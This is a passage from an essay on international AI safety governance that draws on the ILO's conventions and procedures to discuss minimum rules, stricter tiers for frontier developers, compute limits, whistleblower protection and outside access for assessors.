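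Writers who do draw on the ILO mostly borrow its procedures. UNSCEB points out that no internationally coordinated system exists to provide redress for harm from AI, and lists the ILO's regular reports and complaints procedures among those that could offer lessons. A complaints procedure suits harms with identifiable victims, such as discrimination, but is little use after a catastrophe.

*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) looks at the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which sets minimum conditions for seafarers. Governments, shipowners and seafarers' unions drafted it together. It could take effect only after at least 30 countries with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it, and by 2019 it covered 91% of world shipping. States that have ratified it must hold every ship in their ports to the same rules, including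 ships from countries outside the treaty.

Refusing market access to AI models that break the rules, as the Beijing scientists proposed, would work much the same way. But a ship must enter a port, where an inspector can board it. Greenspon notes that the origin of an AI product is harder to establish, since a company in a strict country could secretly buy services from a lax one. People can also download an open-weight model without passing any checkpoint. Greenspon adds that AI differs from shipping in its speed of change, its complexity and its importance to national security.

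The maritime treaty is also a poor example of a purely qualitative floor, since it limits working hours. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) chooses rules that are closer to a purely qualitative floor. A negative right, such as the right not to be enslaved, obliges others to refrain from something. The paper proposes a convention to codify the protected rights, followed by more specific rules and case law. The ILO's ban on forced labour developed in much the same order.

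In *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone discuss AI in the workplace, not catastrophic risk. They warn that companies can undercut any national floor by moving AI-intensive work to the countries with the weakest rules. They propose tying voluntary standards to enforceable law, for example by having courts presume that an employer acted unlawfully if it never carried out a required assessment.

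### Adding levels for the most capable

If a floor requires too little of the most dangerous developers, the obvious solution is to add further rules for them. The ILO adds rules beyond its core standards through technical conventions, which ratifying states must bring into national law, as Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* explains.

Negotiators of AI safety rules should not copy the voluntary part of that design. A state can ignore a technical convention by not ratifying it, and Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has often declined to ratify ILO conventions. If the stricter rules for frontier developers were also optional, they might not bind the developers they were written for. The floor and the stricter rules would have to be in one agreement that applies rules to each developer according to its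 capability. Even then, no treaty can bind a country that refuses to join, so access to other countries' markets would still matter.

Several proposals have a similar structure. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention on AI with a wide scope and specific obligations on subjects where states already agree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would add audits, and a power to pause development, above a compute threshold. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would forbid developing AI that poses an extreme risk until sufficient safety measures exist. It would begin with a core group of countries and eventually apply to all.

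A ban on giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons could stay in force indefinitely, but a limit on computation needs regular revision. Finke recommends that an agreement based on such a limit last five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If countries couldn't agree by then, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. He thinks bans on particular capabilities might not need an expiry clause, because they would address the danger directly. But nobody has yet described levels of capability in a way that developers couldn't get round.

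The added layer is also the right place for numbers that a flat ban would hide. A regulator that oversees five frontier developers could set an overall limit on risk, divide it among them and publish the figures, which it could not do for ten thousand small firms. The figures would still depend on risk estimates that nobody can make reliably, but publishing them would let the public object to them.

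Who chooses those levels matters too. *Democracy must set the standard*, a trade union view published by Social Europe, complains that companies write technical standards for other companies and that unions are often outvoted. The ILO gives workers a quarter of the votes at its conference. No equally organised group represents the people who would die in an AI catastrophe, so governments would have to represent them or create a body that could.

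### Duties that help people find breaches

Bans do little if nobody finds out when developers break them. In labour law, freedom of association helps expose violations as well as improve wages, because a union can report a locked fire exit long before an inspector visits. The nearest equivalents for AI are protection for staff who report dangers and access for outside experts.

These duties suit a shared floor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests checking whether a company notified the authorities before releasing a frontier system, and whether it gave outside assessors its risk assessments and access for testing. An inspector can check both without deciding how safe the system is. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would require developers to document their safety practices throughout development and disclose them to an independent auditor. If this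 requirement were combined with the presumption that Santoro and Stone propose for employers, missing records would count against a developer accused of hiding an incident.

These duties would affect the three developers differently. A rule against punishing whistleblowers would place almost no burden on any of them, though in a firm of ten, managers will probably guess who made the report. The open-weight developer already gives outsiders more access to its models than any law is likely to require, but outsiders still can't see its training data or incident records. A full audit would be a heavy burden for the small firm, so it belongs in the layer for the most capable developers. The small firm could still keep basic records and answer a regulator's questions.

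Frontier developers would probably resist outside access more than they would resist most of the bans. During the ILO's negotiations on gig work in 2025, one proposal would have let workers and their representatives see the source code behind the algorithms that manage them. According to Bot Populi's *Can the New ILO Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, American employers urged their government to stay in the ILO just to oppose it. AI companies have even more valuable secrets to protect, and some of their objections would be reasonable, since a careless assessor could leak a dangerous model. To reduce that risk, assessors could work on the company's premises and take nothing away.

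Even with these protections, the parallel with freedom of association is incomplete. A union can strike until the employer agrees to better terms. A whistleblower or outside assessor can tell the authorities that a model is dangerous, but can't stop its release unless a regulator has the power to act on the warning.
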